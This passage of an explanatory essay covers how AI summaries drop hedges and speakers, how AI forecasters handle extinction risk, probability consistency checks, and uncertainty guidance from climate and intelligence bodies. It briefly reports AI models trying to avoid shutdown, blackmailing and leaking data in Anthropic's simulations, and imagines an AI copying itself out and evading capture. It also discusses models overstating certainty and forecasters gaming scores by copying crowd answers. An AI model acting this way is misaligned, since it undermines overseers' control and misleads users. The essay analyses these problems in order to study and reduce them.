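Their study measured how broad a claim was, which is related to, but distinct from, how certain it sounded. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured certainty directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and had another model judge which version sounded more certain. Simple paraphrases of scientific findings changed the certainty in 38% to 64% of cases. When the models had to write the finding as if for the New York Times, the figure rose to about 75% for the Claude and Gemini models.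 Phrases such as "scientists have discovered" replaced the original hedges.

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to add certainty as to remove it. The exact rates are rough, because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. But the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, so the models probably do add certainty more often than they remove it. People overstate claims too, and Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the media inflate around 30% of scientific findings.

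Repeated rewriting can make more claims sound overly certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, so the four later passes together added as much as the first. News about AI often goes through several rewrites before anyone reads it.

However, there is some evidence that strong models can report a paper faithfully when asked a specific question about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75 questions about cancer research papers without distorting anything, while the much smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven distortions. But both strong models left things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most of any model tested. This makes the result less reassuring for expert warnings, where leaving out one "if" can change what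 the expert said.

### Lost speakers and news assistants

Summaries also leave out who made a claim. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) calls this "attribution drift". In one case, the model turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an undisputed statement about the dangers of TikTok. In other cases, it kept a phrase such as "is seen as" without identifying who held that view. The problem occurred both when the model had the whole document and when it searched for relevant passages.

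The biggest test of consumer products was *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems affected 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including out-of-date information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

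These figures cover many faults besides lost hedges. The EBU and BBC list "over-confident tone" as a separate error in a companion guide, but the headline figures don't show how common it was. The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC test in February 2025, and the products have changed a great deal since then. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't seem to have published a later round by December 2026.

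Training may lead models to inflate claims. Human raters tend to like clear, confident answers, so a model that learns from their ratings may also learn to leave out doubts. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews work showing that models favour decisiveness over uncertainty. It also cites a finding that models explain probabilities less often when the scenario is severe or the user sounds anxious. If this holds for AI risk, frightened people asking about extinction would be among the least likely to have the odds explained to them.

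Language models can also understate claims. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studies models that weaken, correct or avoid a document's claim when they should be summarising it. For example, a model might turn Dr A's 20% into "a small chance" because its training favours a lower figure, which would present the model's opinion to the user as Dr A's.

### How Dr A's interview loses its conditions

Suppose the full transcript shows that Dr A's two numbers depended on regulation. The table follows both remarks through three invented rewrites.

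| Version | Warning | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | "If governments don't regulate AI, I think there's a 20% chance it wipes out humanity by 2050." | "If they do, I am 95% sure we will come through fine." |
| Article | Dr A sees a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2050. | Dr A is 95% sure we will come through fine. |
| Summary of the article | Dr A says AI could wipe out humanity by 2050. | Dr A says we will come through fine. |
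| Briefing based on the summary | AI is set to wipe out humanity by 2050. | Humanity will come through the arrival of AI fine. |

The article drops the conditions, and the summary drops the numbers. The briefing omits "could" and Dr A's name, so it presents one person's opinion about an uncertain future as fact. Each rewrite looks like ordinary editing. But Dr A's two remarks are consistent in the interview and can't both be true as worded in the briefing, so the rewrites have created a contradiction.

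The rewrites exaggerate the reassurance as well as the warning. If Dr A gives regulation a 60% chance, the overall risk is 11%, as worked out earlier. The warning in the briefing raises this to nearly 100%. The reassurance lowers it to zero, which is a smaller change in percentage points but removes the risk entirely. Readers may also be less likely to notice this exaggeration, because they scrutinize a calm sentence less than an alarming one.

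A language model could easily drop the word "current" from Evan Hubinger's statement about the low risk from current models. The statement would then suggest that AI in general is safe.

The experiments don't show whether models strengthen warnings more often than reassurances. Belem and colleagues measured certainty regardless of topic, and a reassurance such as "no sign of disease" can become more certain just as a warning such as "possible disease" can. One test would be to give models matched pairs of hedged warnings and hedged reassurances about AI, and count how many hedges each kind loses.

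### What counts as support

Restoring the hedges would show how confident Dr A is, but not why. A claim about risk can have four main kinds of support, and most expert claims combine them.

- **An experiment.** Researchers put a model in a test and record, say, that it tried to avoid being shut down. Other people can repeat the test, but it shows only what one system did in one situation.
- **A trend.** Someone measures how fast AI systems are improving and extends the line. Readers can check the measurements. They also have to accept that the trend will continue and that more capable systems will be more dangerous.
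- **A worked argument.** Dr A might multiply the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by the chance that it then kills everyone. Readers can dispute either number and see how the answer changes.
- **Bare judgement.** Dr A says that 20% feels about right. Readers can only check whether Dr A's judgement has been good on other subjects.

Judgement offered without evidence can have some value, because people who know a subject well sometimes notice things they can't put into words. But a confident tone doesn't add support. Geoffrey Hinton calls his figures a wild guess, which tells readers what kind of support the figures have. Reassurances need support just as much, and "we will come through fine" can rest on anything from an experiment with safeguards to a hunch.

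Support for one part of a claim doesn't carry over to the rest. If an expert describes a test in which a model deceived its users and then gives extinction a 20% chance, the test is evidence that models can deceive people. Getting from there to 20% takes a further argument, and if the expert doesn't give one, the number is a judgement. A summary that puts the test and the number in the same sentence can make the number look like a result of the test.

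None of these studies tested whether models can tell the four kinds apart. Ni's comparison of bare and argued notes comes closest. Qwen3.5 responded to the arguments, but they were false, and placing them before the question raised its error rate to 67% on average. A model that only checks whether a claim comes with an argument will be easy to mislead, so it also has to check whether the argument is good.

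### Remedies that researchers have tested

Instructions help with some problems, but usually only partly. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested models on material connected with African languages and found that asking them to verify a claim helped less when the prompt stated the claim confidently, which was also when they most often chose the answer named in the prompt. Verification reduced how often they chose that answer from 54% to 27% when the claim was tentative, but only from 75% to 67% when it was confident.

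Belem and colleagues similarly found that prompts reduced changes in certainty but didn't eliminate them. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore the models' original ranking of sources.

Models usually pick each word partly at random, and many programs let the user reduce this randomness. Studies conflict on whether that helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, while Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely word increased changes in certainty, mainly upwards. The studies measured different things in different models, so both results may be correct, but users can't rely on this setting to preserve hedges.

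Changing the model itself can work better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers whether or not a text was repeated. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

Kumar and Chopra identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied deference to sources. When they removed this pattern, Qwen3.5 followed wrong sources on 5% of trivia questions instead of 43%, but other open models improved less, and Gemma 4 hardly changed. Kumar and Chopra didn't test whether the altered models could still learn from correct sources. Ni's results on earlier answers suggest that this gap is serious, because the same thing made the model resist both errors and corrections.

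Most people would suggest going back to the original as the remedy. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) asked a model to judge 74 long Japanese health videos from either the full transcript or one of three shorter versions.

| What the model read | False videos it called real (of 64) | Real videos it called false (of 10) |
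|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Health-related sentences in their original wording | 9 | 4 |
| Passages found by a search program | 14 | 3 |
| Summary | 32 | 2 |

The model accepted half of the false videos when it was given summaries. The summaries contained far fewer hedges than the transcripts, but they also had fewer words expressing certainty or emotion, so lost hedges can't be the whole explanation. The researchers think that summarising made the false videos look more coherent and authoritative.

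This table makes the full transcripts look more useful than they were. With them, the model called 69 of the 74 videos false, and a program that called every video false would have caught all the false ones. The full transcripts still gave the best results on a measure that allows for this imbalance, but the study was small and its models were modest even by 2026 standards.

No study here tested a rule that a model must quote its source. The closest evidence is in the second row of the table, where keeping the speaker's exact sentences led to far fewer missed falsehoods than summarising did, and required much less text than a full transcript. A quotation can still mislead if it leaves out the speaker's "if" clause. A model summarising Dr A should therefore quote the whole sentence, and the interviewer's question if that contains the condition.

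Even an original document can have an overconfident part. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study used only one model and a few journals from one publisher, but it suggests that a model should read beyond the most convenient part of a text, which for an interview is normally the headline.

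A model or a person can also check a finished summary against the original. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this purpose, such as whether the summary has dropped a "may" or turned one person's claim into a broader consensus. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) scores separately whether a rewrite keeps a medical claim and whether it keeps the claim's uncertainty. This matters because a model can keep every claim in an interview and still score low on keeping the uncertainty.

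Labels are a simple way to keep that uncertainty. AI assistants that work on long tasks often compress what they have read into short notes, and hedges are easy to cut. For *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms. One put the doubt in brackets after the claim, and the other gave the source and degree of certainty in labelled fields, much like the record of Dr A's remarks in the previous section. A model then had to compress eight notes into 25 words or fewer.

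| Model | Doubt survived in brackets | Doubt survived in labelled fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 56% |

The labels added about 15 points in both models. Making the bracketed note longer didn't help. In a small pilot, asking the model to restore lost doubts didn't help either, because the next round of compression removed them again. Even with labels, Haiku lost the doubt, or the entire claim, 70% of the time. Such severe compression is unusual, so these figures are better evidence of the benefit of labels than of how often ordinary summaries lose a hedge.

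The labels worked worst on the seven claims where the sources disagreed, helping Haiku somewhat and Sonnet hardly at all. According to Kwon, this is because a single field forces two attributions back into one clause, where the model can cut one of them. Dr A's interview has the same problem, since a single "certainty" field would have to hold both the 20% and the 95%. Giving each remark its own record, with its own condition and date, would probably avoid this, but nobody has tested it.

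## Can AI forecasters give coherent answers about risks that cannot be scored?

Someone who asks a language model how likely AI is to kill us all wants the model's own forecast, and even a perfect record of Dr A's remarks doesn't contain one. We normally decide whether to trust forecasters by scoring their past forecasts, but people can score a forecast of extinction only if humanity survives. If humanity is still here in 2050, a forecast of 20% gets a Brier score of 0.04, where lower is better, and a forecast of 0.01% gets almost exactly zero. The lower forecast therefore gets the better score whenever anyone can do the scoring, however large the risk was. A model trained only on outcomes that people had observed would learn to answer 0%.

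Scores also come late, because nobody can give a forecast about 2050 a final score until 2050, when the model that made it will be long obsolete. Researchers have therefore looked for things they can check sooner, such as whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

### How good AI forecasters are when somebody can check

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that by July several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's standing test. The top system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

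Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made forecasts for this test in 2024, so the models are being compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the point is fair. The institute says the statistical adjustment it uses to account for this gap gets less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found a different problem. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price on its market questions. By August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and none, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had beaten it by more than luck would explain. A program that copied the price would have been hard to tell apart from the best forecasters.

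The forecasting website Metaculus avoids both problems by running live contests between bots and ten of its own Pro forecasters, whose answers the bots can't see. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of top bots trailed the humans by 20 points per question, where zero is a draw. In spring 2026 it trailed by 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten humans still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 together scored 12 points below the humans, presumably because the weak bots outweighed the strong ones.

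These questions are very different from questions about extinction. One in the spring set was about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and the whole set had answers by May. Good forecasters also keep doing badly on AI progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. A single surprise is weak evidence, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen. Alexander points to many other misses, all of them underestimates, though some of the experts he consulted don't think there is a problem.

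Part of the cause may be a habit of favoring the status quo. Metaculus tells its own bots to put extra weight on it because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for questions about Tesla, but it might push the estimate too low for a risk that depends on the world changing very fast.

### Ten rules and a bettor

We can check whether a forecaster's answers agree with one another without waiting for any outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) automates this check with ten rules. A program takes a question, writes logically related ones, and asks the model each one separately so that it can't adjust one answer to match another. In the table, P and Q are any two events.

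| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P and its opposite add up to 100% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of the same event get the same probability |
| Consequence | If P guarantees Q, P is no likelier than Q |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than either alone, and at least P + Q − 100% |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as the likelier of the two, and at most P + Q |
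| AndOr | P + Q = "P or Q" + "P and Q" |
| But | "P or Q" = P + "Q without P" |
| Cond | P × "Q if P" = "P and Q" |
| CondCond | The same multiplication for a chain of three events |
| ExpEvidence | P = the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by how likely Q is |

Earlier examples used several of these checks. Consequence means that extinction by 2036 can't be more likely than extinction by 2050. Dr A's overall risk of 11% came from using ExpEvidence to combine the risks with and without regulation. Dr A's 20% and 95% break Negation because the probabilities that something will and won't happen must add up to 100%.

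No model's probabilities satisfy such rules exactly, so Paleka and colleagues needed a way to measure the violations. They imagine a bettor who treats the model's probabilities as prices. If the probabilities are inconsistent, the bettor can choose bets that make money whatever happens, which traders call *arbitrage*. The measure is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee. Prices move as the bettor trades, which limits the profit. Moving the price of an event from an old probability to a new one earns the natural logarithm of new ÷ old if the event happens. If it doesn't happen, the same formula applies to the old and new probabilities that it won't.

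For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities p and q, the sure profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

If we again treat "fine" as the opposite of extinction, Dr A's numbers give √(0.2 × 0.05) = 0.1 and √(0.8 × 0.95) = 0.872. These add up to 0.972, so Dr A's score is −2 ln 0.972, or about 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster who gave 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite would score roughly 0.01, and Dr A's score is nearly six times that.

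To collect the profit, the bettor moves both prices to a repaired estimate of about 10.3% for extinction (0.1 ÷ 0.972) and 89.7% for coming through fine.

| What happens | Profit on "extinction" | Profit on "fine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | −0.6645 | +0.7218 | +0.0573 |
| No extinction | +0.1146 | −0.0573 | +0.0573 |

Repair by squared error gave 12.5%, the ordinary average of the two implied risks. The logarithmic version adjusts the odds by ratios instead. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, and a 5% risk is odds of 1 to 19. Dividing the higher odds and multiplying the lower odds by the same factor, roughly 2.2, brings both to the repaired odds of about 1 to 8.7.

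The logarithm makes the measure stricter near 0% and 100%, but it is still lenient about small risks. A model that gives extinction 1% and survival 99.99% has implied extinction risks of 1% and 0.01%, which differ a hundredfold, yet it passes because its score is only about 0.008. Paleka's team chose the failure threshold with a presidential election in mind. Anyone who uses the check on extinction should also compare the two implied risks as a ratio.

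### Are consistent models more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some questions came from prediction sites and others were written from news articles. All had since resolved, so the researchers could compare each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters who broke the rule more were also less accurate. The last column is for o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time.

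| Check | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news | o1-mini failures (sites, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47%, 45% |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48%, 48% |

The conditional checks predicted accuracy very well, but there were few forecasters and many checks, so the 0.92 correlation is probably partly luck. The negation check, which tests the rule Dr A broke, correlated with accuracy in opposite directions on the two sets of questions, so it would be a poor basis for ranking models. o1-mini failed it more than half the time. Better models also tend to be better at everything, including exams. All ten checks combined predicted accuracy only a little better than a standard exam of college-level knowledge did. The combined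 checks correlated with the models' Brier scores at 0.62 and 0.49, while error rates on the exam correlated at 0.55 and 0.38.

The researchers then tried repairing GPT-4o-mini's answers. Their program prompted the model with a question and its opposite, or a question and a paraphrase, and returned the repaired probability. This made the model more consistent on the rule used for the repair, and repeating the process helped further, but it didn't reliably improve consistency on other rules or accuracy. The repair theorem applied to Dr A guarantees a better total score for the whole set of answers, but the program reported only one answer from each set. For example, if extinction happens, Dr A's repaired 10.3% scores worse than the original 20%, even though the pair as a whole scores better.

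Newer models are still incoherent, though by very different amounts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 14 related questions about how a share price would move the next day. They measured how much profit per dollar staked a bettor could guarantee with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Dr A would lose 7.5 cents. The models' losses ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while their Brier scores differed by less than a tenth. Ranking the models by coherence still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. This is stronger evidence than the 2024 results that coherent models forecast better, but it comes from one narrow kind of question. Some of the models may also have seen the share prices in training,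 which would make them look more accurate than they are.

Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks made the forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, less coherent. Its coherence fell when users mentioned that they had drunk coffee, that their phone battery was at 70%, or that they were scared about the share. Some of these remarks raised incoherence about tenfold. People who ask a chatbot about extinction quite often say that they are frightened.

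The model's forecasts were also three to four times as incoherent for dates two, five or ten years ahead as for the next day. The longer-range questions had more complicated wording, so the time span may not be the cause, and the forecasts were no less coherent at ten years than at two. But these questions are the study's closest equivalent to a forecast for 2050, and the researchers could test the answers for coherence without waiting ten years.

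Asking all 14 questions in one message removed almost all the incoherence. A user who wants a forecast of AI risk could easily ask about extinction, survival, takeover and the relevant conditions together. But this is a weaker test of whether the model had a settled view to begin with, because a model that sees all the questions can make its answers add up, as AI researchers had to on a survey form with five boxes.

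### Training a model to be consistent

If incoherence is bad and easy to measure, the obvious next step is to train it away. The trouble is that a model can be consistent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. By the arithmetic in their table it also passes Consequence, And, Or and AndOr, which makes seven out of ten. It fails only But, Cond and CondCond. (Those three had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps partly because a lazy forecaster can't pass them by sitting on the fence.)

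More checks would catch the fence-sitter but not a coherent extremist like Dr D. The bettor could not exploit a model that had learned to say 0% for extinction and 100% for survival, because those answers are consistent.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, therefore recommends penalizing incoherence only in addition to using other training signals. The experiments so far suggest this is right. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), a small model trained with such a penalty became coherent, and it was more accurate about facts than a model trained without the penalty. But the training also rewarded the model for matching known answers, and when the researchers dropped the penalty and kept that reward, a meaningful share of the improvement on opposites remained.

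Training on outcomes alone can improve coherence too. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on forecasting questions with known answers. The researchers then tested it on questions that Paleka's team had written about events up to 2028. Its arbitrage score fell by 15% overall and by 75% on And, but it got worse on Negation, the kind of inconsistency Dr A showed.

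### Nearer events

Another substitute for a score is to find near-term events whose outcomes should change our minds about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding them, called *conditional trees*, between May 2022 and October 2023, and tried it out by interviewing 24 people about risks from advanced AI.

Imagine that Dr A picks an event, such as an AI system copying itself out of a company's computers and evading capture for a month before 2030. Dr A gives this a 20% chance and puts the risk of extinction by 2050 at 40% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The overall risk is still

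0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 8% + 12% = 20%.

In 2030 we can score Dr A's 20% forecast for the escape, and Dr A has promised to move to a p(doom) of 40% or 15% depending on whether it happens. This is more useful than a p(doom) alone because it stops Dr A from explaining away the result. But it doesn't test the 40% or the 15%, since someone who thinks the escape would have no bearing on extinction can forecast it just as well and stay at 0.1%.

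In the tournament of superforecasters and specialists, the most and least worried participants largely agreed about the near term. Nearer events will be most useful where the two groups expect different outcomes, and people who disagree about 2100 may have to work quite hard to find such events.

### Chains of conditional questions

A forecaster can also split the risk into parts, such as the chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2050 and the chance that it wipes out humanity if somebody does. This shows where the disagreement lies. Observers could eventually score the first part but not the second, because nobody would be left to record a "yes".

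Errors also compound when a forecaster multiplies probabilities. If a forecaster breaks the path to extinction into five steps and sets each probability at 90% of its correct value, the product is 59% of what it should be (0.9⁵).

AI forecasters may be particularly weak on conditional questions. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before he wrote, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, almost as if they had misunderstood the idea. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the models are still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measurement. The weakness is serious because nearly every careful estimate of extinction risk is conditional, and the conditional checks were the ones that best predicted accuracy in 2024.

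A conditional probability can also be mistaken for an estimate of a policy's effect. A minister who asks for the risk "if governments regulate AI" wants to know what regulation would do. But governments might regulate only after a frightening accident, so regulation would tend to occur where the risk was already higher. A forecaster could then correctly give a higher risk with regulation than without it, even if regulation makes everyone safer. Alexander describes a way to test whether AI forecasters can distinguish a conditional probability from the effect of an action. Researchers at the institute use Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes. They can't rerun real history this way, but the experiment might at least show which models understand the distinction.

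### Forecasting what a skilled panel will say

In 2021 Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring*, in which forecasters earn rewards for predicting the median answer of another skilled group. Neither group can see the other's work, so a forecaster's best strategy should be to think carefully about the question and expect the other group to reach the same answer. Forecasters receive their rewards within weeks, even for a question about 2100. On questions whose answers became known, the method worked about as well as ordinary scoring.

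Scoring a language model on how well it predicts a panel's forecast has two weaknesses. First, the answer depends largely on which panel is chosen. In the tournament, the median AI specialist put the risk of extinction about eight times as high as the median superforecaster did. Second, a model can score well by looking up the panel's answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this affects ForecastBench, which compares models with the human crowd on questions that haven't resolved. A system that finds the crowd's forecast online gets a perfect score by copying it. *Pitfalls* recommends rewarding a model only for how far it beats the crowd. This is sensible for elections, but for extinction we would need to know the outcome to tell whether the model had beaten the crowd.

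There is some evidence that agreement with a crowd is the wrong target even when nobody cheats. Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1 to bring the model's forecasts closer to those of the site's users. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own research, the tuned prompt did worse in a live tournament than the untuned one, averaging 2.8 points per question against 4.7. The review lists several possible reasons, such as outdated crowd forecasts, but doesn't test them.

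### Do models repeat published p(doom) figures?

A model that answers "10%" may have reasoned its way to that figure or repeated one from its training data. The largest relevant study is Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In November, Kauk asked 241 models without web access for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, using the exact wording of AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

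| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The models agree with one another far more than the researchers do, but they learned from much the same text, so their answers are not independent. Kauk thinks the figure plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the companies' later training. If so, a user who gets 10% from each of five chatbots has something closer to one opinion than five, and a false impression that the question is nearly settled.

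Only 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The other 82% may still have drawn on them, since the explanations were short and Kauk didn't analyse the models' longer reasoning. The models aren't simply repeating the survey's median for this question, which was 5%, but they might be repeating another published figure. The survey's median was 10% for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control, which 88% of the models' answers named as the most likely cause, and 10% is also the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's usual range.

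Some of Kauk's other results are relevant but don't settle the question. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk raises the possibility that more capable models have better information about their own abilities, but they may instead reproduce more of what worried people have written. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together than those of older models, but no higher or lower overall. Letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate, though it raised the top of the range the model gave as plausible. If the models were basing their estimates on the evidence, those estimates would probably have moved slightly up or down as AI advanced or as the models reasoned for longer.

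For a clean test, Kauk suggests training a model without the published estimates and checking whether it still gives 10%. That would be expensive. Telling an existing model to ignore what it has read is easier but unreliable. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models told to act as if they lacked some information forecast very differently from models that actually lacked it.

Consistency checks might be an easier test. A model should never give disaster through loss of control a higher probability than AI disaster of any kind, because the second includes the first. But a model that has memorised the survey medians instead of reasoning through the question might well answer 10% for loss of control and 5% for any AI disaster if asked in separate conversations.

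## What should a model write when its sources contradict themselves?

Long before language models existed, climate scientists and intelligence analysts were writing about risks that nobody could measure properly, and both groups have published rules for doing so. AI companies have begun to publish rules for their models too. These rules weren't written for Dr A's case, but they cover most of what a model has to decide when an expert's numbers are inconsistent. They differ on the important question of whether to give a number at all when there is little evidence.

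### AI companies' rules

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in its Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same for its Claude models in a constitution. Many developers have published nothing as detailed. The Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) lists six such developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) forbids models to steer users towards an agenda of their own, including by "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". It also treats deliberately withholding important information as a kind of lie. A model that quoted only Dr A's warning to frighten people would break both rules. But the distortions researchers have found in models' summaries look more careless than deliberate, so the more relevant rule is probably to avoid factual and reasoning errors, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists among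 the February 2025 rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

On the same list, "Express uncertainty" is only a guideline. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may relax a guideline when the context suggests it, but that the rules on truthfulness and objectivity apply unless users or developers explicitly override them. If the ranking still holds, a model could leave out some of an expert's doubts when the user seems to want a short answer, as long as the result isn't misleading.

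According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update to the Model Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. A user who has read Chen's headline might ask why Jacob Coxon thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. Before explaining anyone's reasons, the model should say that the 10% figure was Evan Hubinger's and covered a decade.

OpenAI presents the Model Spec as a target and doesn't claim that its models always meet it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how often they do, using 596 short prompts. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, at 89%, but it also graded the answers and may have graded its own too generously. The prompts covered 225 rules, an average of fewer than three prompts per rule, which is too few to show how reliably a model follows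 any one of them.

### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, asks its authors to distinguish likelihood from confidence. *Likelihood* is the probability of an event, while *confidence* describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. You can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads but have very low confidence in any figure for the probability of human extinction. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, warn against reading a confidence level as a probability.

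US intelligence analysts also distinguish confidence from likelihood, partly because of a disastrous October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The estimate, which preceded the war, used confidence language without explaining it, according to the National Intelligence University. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on how well analysts express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, now bans analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence (*Analytic Standards*, 2015).

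In ordinary speech, people don't separate confidence from likelihood. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* gives the example of someone who is "highly confident" that New England will win the Super Bowl, meaning that they think a win is very likely. Dr A's "95% sure" likewise expresses only a strong expectation. If a model rewrites it as "Dr A has high confidence", a climate scientist would take it to mean that Dr A has good evidence.

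Both organisations also define probability words, but they define them differently. The table gives the narrowest term on each organisation's main scale.

| Probability | Climate panel | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 20% | Unlikely | Very unlikely or unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |
| 95% | Very likely | Very likely or almost certain |

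Both of Dr A's numbers fall exactly on a boundary between two American terms, so an analyst could correctly call a 20% risk of extinction either "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that climate authors apply their scales inconsistently and that the differences between those scales remain unclear. When an expert has given a number, a model should repeat it, because translating it into a word can only lose information.

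Mastrandrea and colleagues also suggest that authors consider giving both the chance of a bad outcome and the chance of avoiding it, because people find a 10% chance of dying more alarming than a 90% chance of surviving. If Dr A's interviewer had done this, the 20% chance of extinction would have come with an 80% chance of survival, and the conflict with "95% sure we will come through fine" would have been obvious.

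### Advice for editors

The rules written closest to the events of September 2026 are for journalists and journal editors. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026), the physicist and science communicator Davila Montenegro worries that people repeat Coxon's "could kill us all by the end of the decade" as if it were a date. Davila Montenegro asks editors to say near the top of an article what kind of evidence supports an alarming claim, keep qualifying words in headlines, link to the original, and explain whether a probability is somebody's judgement or the output of a specified model.

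Much of this would work as instructions for a language model. One example in the article shows why the kind of evidence matters. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models had blackmailed people and leaked confidential information in simulated companies. The tests deliberately restricted the harmless options, so they show that models can do these things, but not how often they would in real use. Davila Montenegro argues that the tests provide even less evidence about the probability of extinction.

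Davila Montenegro also wants editors to disclose an expert's interests without treating them as proof of insincerity. He warns against reassurance without evidence too, so a model following his advice should check reassurances as closely as warnings.

### Why a summary shouldn't repair the numbers

ODNI tells analysts to separate information from their own assumptions and judgements. In Dr A's interview, the 20% and the 95% are information. Splitting the difference to get 12.5% is a judgement, and other reasonable methods give about 10% or 17%.

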